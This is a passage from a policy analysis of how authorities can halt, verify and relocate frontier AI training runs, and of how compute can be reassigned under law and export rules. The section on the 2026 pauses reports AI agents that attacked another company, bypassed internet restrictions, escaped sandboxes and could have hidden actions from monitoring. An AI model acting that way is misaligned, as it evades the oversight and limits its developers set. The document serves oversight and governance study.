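A well-run job loses little work if it is stopped suddenly. With the 19-minute save interval calculated earlier for Meta's run, it would lose about ten minutes of work on average, which would cost about $8,650 on 10,000 H100s at AWS's reservation price.

The better argument for a final checkpoint is that it gives everyone a definite end point. A checkpoint normally records how many steps the run has completed, so if a later copy has a higher number, someone has continued training. An orderly shutdown also gives the software time to finish writing its logs.

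But a grace period also gives the developer time to send a copy elsewhere. Sending only the weights of a trillion-parameter model, without the rest of the checkpoint, takes less than three minutes at 100 gigabits a second. Ideally, the provider would block outgoing traffic first, let the job save to storage at the same site and then stop it. If the model is attacking other computers during training, stopping the job immediately is safer, and the developer can go back to the previous checkpoint.

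### Locking the checkpoints and checking the stop

Pausing training doesn't stop anyone from using the half-trained model. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few chips in a single cluster. The authority therefore has to protect the saved weights as well as stop the chips.

Locking the known copies of the checkpoints is more practical than deleting them. Deletion would prevent the run from resuming and remove evidence, and it might still miss some copies. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints, and the largest openly published models take up only about a terabyte. To lock the known copies, the developer lists where they are, each storage provider blocks reading and copying, and an inspector records a digital fingerprint of each file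 to detect later changes. Each provider should also keep its log of earlier downloads, which may point to copies missing from the list.

To confirm the stop, an official can compare three records:

- The allocation logs should show no active training machines for the customer, including in other regions.
- The network logs should show no further exchange of updates between the sites.
- The power meter should show a drop of roughly the right size.

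One-third of a 10,000-chip run draws about 4.2 megawatts at the rate used earlier. The metered power should fall by somewhat less than that, because idle chips still use some power. If it falls by only one megawatt, most of the chips are probably still working, although they may be working for another customer. The official should therefore take the reading before the provider reassigns the machines.

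None of these records covers a provider that the authority doesn't know about. To find one, it needs the orchestrator's log, the developer's payment records or an employee willing to give information.

### Terms for resuming

An order should state what the developer has to show, who will check it and when the authority will decide. A precautionary pause can become a ban by default if the order sets no date for that decision. The order also needs a test, because otherwise the run will resume on that date whether or not anyone has dealt with the problem.

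The developer may have to keep paying for machines during the pause. Ten thousand H100s at AWS's reservation price cost about $1.25 million a day, or $17.4 million for a two-week pause, and AWS's standard reservations are not refundable. The reservation may also end during a long pause, leaving the developer with permission to resume but no machines. Both risks are reasons to decide quickly and to let parts of the work restart as they pass their checks.

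### Who can order training to stop

Neither the EU nor the United States seems to have a law that expressly lets an official order any developer to stop training, though several legal powers come close.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and access to a model for testing. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a risk when its evaluation has raised serious concern. The same article lets it ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall it. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

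The power to keep a model off the market is much clearer than any power to stop its training, which Article 93 doesn't mention. For a model already on the market, the Commission could argue that pausing further training is a way of reducing risk. For an unreleased model, the developer could reply that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the duty to notify the Commission can begin before release, so the Act covers unreleased models to some extent.

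The US Commerce Department has used export law to restrict finished models. On a Friday in June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied to foreigners inside and outside the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

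The case is good evidence that an order to a cooperative developer can take effect within hours. It also shows how a narrow order can have broad effects. But it didn't concern training. A similar order about an unfinished model might slow the run by keeping foreign engineers from working on it, but that would be a new use of the power.

The procedure drew as much criticism as the decision. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). According to The Irish Times, agencies within the same department had tested and approved Fable days before its release, and comparable OpenAI models stayed available. Anthropic also said the order didn't specify the security concern, and without a reason for a stop order, a developer doesn't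 know what it has to fix before it can resume.

Emergency powers are strongest against foreign developers. Heim and Egan note that President Biden's 2023 order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for its planned reports on foreign cloud customers. That law lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. Sanctions under it can forbid US companies from serving a named foreign developer, which could end the developer's access to every US provider at once. Using the law against an American company's run at home would be much harder to justify. The order's reporting duties for US developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns production for national defense. Using that act to stop a run would also be untested.

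The California and New York laws on frontier models rely mainly on safety plans, incident reports and fines. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, instead asked a judge to bar OpenAI from creating new models without independent oversight, as *La Floride demande une injonction pour empêcher OpenAI de poursuivre le développement* reports. The request is part of a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and assisted people who carried out shootings. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier thinks OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

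An injunction would bind OpenAI itself, so moving a run to another provider wouldn't avoid it. But the court would have to link a ban on developing new products to the harm that existing ones allegedly caused. OpenAI also argues that rules should apply to the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request for an injunction but no ruling.

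Federal policy has favored self-regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement by six companies to monitor models during training and accept outside audits. A new federal task force has 120 days to report to President Trump. Its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should have to report security breaches (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Its chair, Jay Clayton, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" without holding development back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Reporting duties would help an official notice a dangerous run, but the official would still need separate authority to stop it.

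### Ninety days to cut off existing customers

The November 2026 export rule shows how an authority can make data centers stop serving customers they had accepted lawfully. The rule gives data centers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license, and applying by then isn't enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An operator that continues without a license risks restrictions on future exports to it, a serious threat to a business that needs new chips.

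Ninety days is a long time compared with a large training run. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, the number of chips that can complete 10^25 FLOP between the rule's start and its deadline is:

- 90 days = 7.8 million seconds
- 10^25 ÷ (7.8 million × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3,200 H100s

A restricted company with 10,000 H100s could start such a run on the day the rule took effect and finish it about two months before the deadline. With 2,500 chips, the run would take 116 days and be about 78% complete at the deadline. If the license requirement starts at 12 million TPP, as several law firms believe, the operator might avoid it by cutting the customer to 757 chips. The remaining 26 days of work would then take about 86 days.

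This schedule is reasonable for ending a commercial relationship, because it gives operators time to apply for licenses and lets customers move ordinary services without a sudden failure. It would be a poor way to stop a particular run, because a customer that knows when it will lose its machines can prepare its checkpoints and look for another provider. The run may then move instead of ending.

### The pauses of 2026

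OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents (AI models that act on their own using software tools) attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had also found early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

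OpenAI also set a rule for future stops. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

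The rule was tested a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In that time, 10,000 H100s would complete less than half a percent of a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the delay would hardly matter to a training threshold. It matters much more when the model is acting on outside systems. OpenAI had direct control of the run and still took this long, so an authority working through several companies should expect to need longer unless it has rehearsed the procedure.

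OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further security tests, but wouldn't resume training the model involved. In those tests, other agents found unknown software flaws and escaped from restricted environments, and OpenAI made repairs before restarting on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days. That count seems to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

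Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated settings in which a model practices tasks.

All these pauses were voluntary, and in each one a single company decided what to stop and when to resume. When Florida asked for a court order, OpenAI replied that it had already paused its most advanced training and would resume only with more safeguards. It did so three days after the request became public.

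Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI's August post contains no usage or power records that could confirm the pause. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pauses are decent evidence that a developer can stop frontier training for days or weeks and restart it, but they provide little evidence about whether an authority could force an unwilling developer with several providers to stop.

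### Proposals for an international halt

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and so may a country that stops its own developers. Some researchers therefore propose a halt that many governments would adopt and verify together.

Barnett describes such a plan, based on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. Governments would prohibit training above a set amount of computation and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory and inspect one another for compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett argues only that governments should keep the ability to impose the halt, not that they must impose it now.

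Mobile training makes monitoring harder, because a developer could combine clusters that are each small enough to go unmonitored. Barnett suggests adopting Rahman's memory limit or lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters. If governments don't trust the monitoring, they could disconnect the chips from power and let inspectors from rival countries confirm the disconnection. This is easier to verify than a claim about which jobs are running, but it also stops every useful service on those chips.

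Better algorithms are a harder problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. After two years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would need:

- at 3-fold a year: 10^25 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- at 60-fold a year: 10^25 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, would take about five and a half years to complete the first run but only five days to complete the second. Governments could lower the threshold from time to time at the slower rate, but chip monitoring alone would fail quickly at the faster one.

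Barnett therefore expects that any halt lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research. Governments might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This would intrude on people as well as companies, and researchers could move to countries that don't take part. Watching human researchers will become less useful if AI systems learn to do the research.

The political objections are at least as serious. Governments may refuse inspections of military data centers, and without inspections, rivals can't rule out secret training. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can agree to such inspections, but a training run, unlike a missile, can be copied over a network. A halt would also need a credible penalty for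 violations, which Barnett says could mean military force in extreme cases. Leaders may be unwilling to threaten that over a training run, especially if their economies depend on AI and their voters want more of it.

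## Moving a run, or giving its machines to others

After stopping a training run, an authority can let the developer continue it at a site that officials can supervise, or give its machines to another user.

### When a run is worth moving

If officials can already enter the data center, sending inspectors is cheaper than moving the run. Moving it makes more sense when the data center is in a country that won't cooperate or when the provider doesn't keep usable logs. It can also help when the run is spread across several sites, because moving it to one site would leave officials with one set of logs and one power meter to check.

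The old copies of the checkpoint have to stay locked after the move. Otherwise the developer could continue the run under supervision at one site and secretly train a second version at another. Officials also need to know that the new site is continuing the same run. Before the old site gives up its machines, they could ask both sites to train for the same few steps from the same checkpoint and data. The results should nearly match, with small rounding differences if the sites use different chips. A large difference would mean the checkpoint, the data or the settings had changed.

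### What the destination needs

| Requirement | What the run needs | What the developer can do if the site falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Enough total speed, and support for the number formats in use | Use more chips; rewrite parts of the software for another maker's chips |
| Memory | Room for the weights, the optimizer's averages and intermediate results | Divide each copy of the model among more chips |
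| Network | Fast links between the chips that share a copy of the model | Train in separate groups with low-communication methods |
| Software | Compatible versions of the training program, and the training data | Copy the whole software setup and test it |
| Free capacity | Thousands of machines at the same time, until the run ends | Wait, train more slowly or displace other users |
| Security | An encrypted transfer, and a site that protects the weights | Improve the site first or choose another |

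Memory sets a minimum number of chips. A trillion-parameter model with 14 terabytes of weights and optimizer averages needs at least:

- 14,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 = 175 H100s
- 14,000 gigabytes ÷ 192 gigabytes per B200 ≈ 73 B200s

Intermediate results take up more memory, but a site with thousands of chips should have enough. Switching to a different chip type is also manageable if the same company makes both. At the speeds assumed earlier, about 4,400 B200s could replace 10,000 H100s.

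Whether a run can move usually depends on free capacity, including when a large run has lost its machines. Engineers can probably adapt the software in days or weeks, but the wait for chips may be much longer. The developer could accept a smaller site and a slower run. If the slower run would take too long, the authority has to take machines from another customer.

Security can also rule out a site that has enough chips. Encryption protects the checkpoint in transit, but the chips normally need unencrypted weights to continue training, so staff at the destination might be able to copy the weights. The developer will object strongly if the destination belongs to a competitor, such as Google.

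As with stop orders, no EU or US law seems to expressly let officials order a run to be moved, but an authority that can stop the run could make moving it a condition of resuming it.

### How providers already displace customers

Providers reassign machines every day. A cluster's scheduling software gives each job a priority, and when a higher-priority job needs machines that are busy, the software stops lower-priority jobs to free them. In the cloud, a customer's priority depends mostly on its contract, with reserved capacity first, then on-demand, then spot.

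Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips in use, of which 6,000 are reserved, 2,500 on demand and 1,500 spot. If an authority needs 2,000 chips, the provider can take all the spot chips and 500 from on-demand customers. If the authority needs 5,000, at least 1,000 have to come from customers with reservations. The chips may also be spread across several buildings, so the provider might have to move other customers to free up a block of chips connected by a fast network.

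Reserved customers have paid for guaranteed access to machines, often in advance. A provider that gives those machines to others may owe refunds or damages, and future customers will pay less for its reservations. Taking machines from spot users first is awkward for an authority because the largest runs probably use reserved capacity. Spot users are more likely to be researchers and small companies that chose the cheapest terms.

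### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own needs ahead of a supplier's other contracts. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an official can attach a priority rating to an order. The supplier generally has to accept the order and fill it before any unrated orders, even those placed earlier. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders come before DO orders.

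The act also allows allocation orders, which can require a company to set capacity aside for future rated orders, direct it to do or stop doing something, or limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use. Both powers cover services and facilities as well as goods, so they could plausibly cover rented computing. A rated order for 5,000 chips would force the provider in the example to displace some reserved customers.

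The order must serve national defense, which the act defines to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Testing a model that can attack power grids might qualify, but giving academics more computing power would be much harder to justify.

The Defense Department routinely uses ratings for its own purchases, and the government used the act for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. There seems to be no public case of officials using either power to take rented AI chips from one customer and give them to another. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the act only to collect information.

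A displaced customer might get no compensation. The act protects a supplier from damages when it breaks one contract to comply with a rated order, which leaves the customer to sue the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for a year, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer who had contracted for some of it. But in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the court compensated a paper mill when the government took water that the mill had a right to use. A developer whose contract promises 10,000 chips of some type looks more like the steel buyer. A developer that has leased particular machines has a better argument that the government took something it held.

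### License conditions

Export licenses already influence who gets chips first. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China and Macau. A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 to qualify, which allows Nvidia's H200 but not the B200. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that exporters must also certify that the US has enough supply and that the sale won't delay American orders, which in effect gives American customers priority.

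By May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, according to anonymous sources cited in The Star's *US clears chip sales to 10 China firms as Nvidia eyes breakthrough* (2026). But a license doesn't oblige anyone to sell. In November, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips to China, including the H200, WFTV reported.

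Under the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, a country could have doubled its default allocation of chips by making certain commitments to the US government, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

A license under the November 2026 rule could, in principle, require a customer's run to move to or stay at a named site where officials can supervise it, with automatic failover switched off and logs open to inspection. It is unclear whether BIS will impose such conditions. In a Financial Times story carried by CNA, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, an executive at one cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the license.

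### Capacity that a government buys or owns

A government can avoid most of these legal problems by reserving machines like any other customer and choosing who uses them. It could also pay a provider for an option on 10,000 chips, which spot customers would use until the government needed them. Those customers would have agreed in advance to be interrupted in exchange for a lower price.

Some governments pay for machines of their own. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, funded by the British government, has 5,448 accelerators of the H100's generation. At the H100 speed assumed earlier:

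- 5,448 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP a second
- 10^25 ÷ (2.2 × 10^18) ≈ 4.6 million seconds, or 53 days

A computer of this size could therefore host a supervised run up to the EU's threshold, but its usual users would lose access to it for almost two months. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, they would lose access for about a year and a half.

### Who should get computing power

Sastry and colleagues write that governments can use computing power to see who is using it, allocate it, and enforce rules. Allocation, in their broad sense, could mean changing the overall pace of AI development, directing more computing power to safety research or defenses against misuse, or spreading it more evenly between and within countries. The argument for intervening is that the market gives chips to whoever will pay most, even if another use would benefit the public more or carry less risk.

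The obvious danger is that officials who decide which projects deserve chips can favor politically connected companies. Rivals will suspect favoritism even when the officials choose fairly. Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over computing could concentrate power. Countries voice such suspicions openly, as Beijing did when it called the November rule "economic coercion", according to WFTV.

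Investors will also put less money into data centers if a government may later decide who can use them. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. After the rule came out, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project, and ByteDance may drop the deal, according to two people cited by CNA. The rule restricts only some customers, so an open-ended power to reassign any customer's machines would presumably worry lenders more.

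These objections are weaker when a government subsidises new capacity, because nobody loses machines they had already paid for. Such subsidies do little in an emergency, though, because new data centers take a long time to build.

### Chips meant for Chinese tenants

The November rule led suppliers to redirect chips, but no official chose the new users. Nvidia had already begun to limit Chinese business. On 3 November, the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and hasn't confirmed it, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

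After the rule came out, chip sellers told specialised cloud providers to exclude all Chinese companies if they wanted to keep buying chips, according to a CNBC report summarised by Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The rule is less strict, because a data center usually needs no license to rent up to 757 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent. Sellers presumably found it safer to rule out all Chinese customers than to rely on each provider's count. A small Chinese company could lose access that the law allows, and would have no official decision to appeal.

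Chip sellers also began looking for new buyers. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, CNBC's sources described an unusually large number of Nvidia chips for sale, including thousands of B300s, a successor to the B200. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had told his company that the sale was connected to the rule. Two anonymous sources said the chips appeared to have been meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. If B300s train about as fast as B200s, 3,000 of them could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 43 days.

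Data centers in Asia were meanwhile trying to rent their surplus capacity to American customers, according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Jain didn't name the sellers or buyers, and his company, which is building an exchange for computing capacity, gains from attention to this market. On Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But prices had already been falling in October, before the rule, and were still 58% higher than a year earlier, so the drop is only weak evidence for Jain's account.

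These reports mostly concern chips that sellers had not yet installed and capacity that no customer had rented. None describes a provider taking machines from a training run in progress and giving them to someone else. They show that suppliers can redirect future capacity within days, but not how a supplier would handle a customer partway through a reserved contract.

Replacement customers may also be hard to find. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that there weren't enough non-Chinese clients outside the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. American companies are the natural alternative, partly because they are exempt from the rule's country-based license requirement. If they don't want the capacity, some of it may go unused.

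### Whether Chinese developers lost the capacity

Nobody has yet shown publicly how much computing power Chinese developers lost. Tencent said it had less available, but large leases may continue until the rule's deadline for existing data centers. Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware.

Before the rule, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 chips of the B200's generation in Europe to serve its models to users. The rule applies worldwide, so moving from Thailand to Europe wouldn't avoid it. It doesn't cover Chinese-made chips, but Tom's Hardware puts this year's total supply at up to 3.5 million chips, against demand well above 5 million.

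Smuggled chips are another possibility, but a large run on them would be very expensive. Traders in China were asking about $3 million for a server with eight B300s, compared with $550,000 in the US, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The New York Post, which reported the offers, couldn't verify them, and some may be scams. Tom's Hardware had already reported a price of $2.8 million for October, so most of the premium existed before the rule. Even if a buyer could find the 375 servers needed for 3,000 chips, they would cost about $1.1 billion at $3 million each, compared with $206 million at the US price.

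To settle the question, an official would need the serial numbers of the redirected chips, the names of the companies now using them, and each Chinese developer's total capacity before and after the rule. Even the chips' new owners are mostly unknown. If a new owner rents the chips to a reseller, the original Chinese customer could still end up using them.
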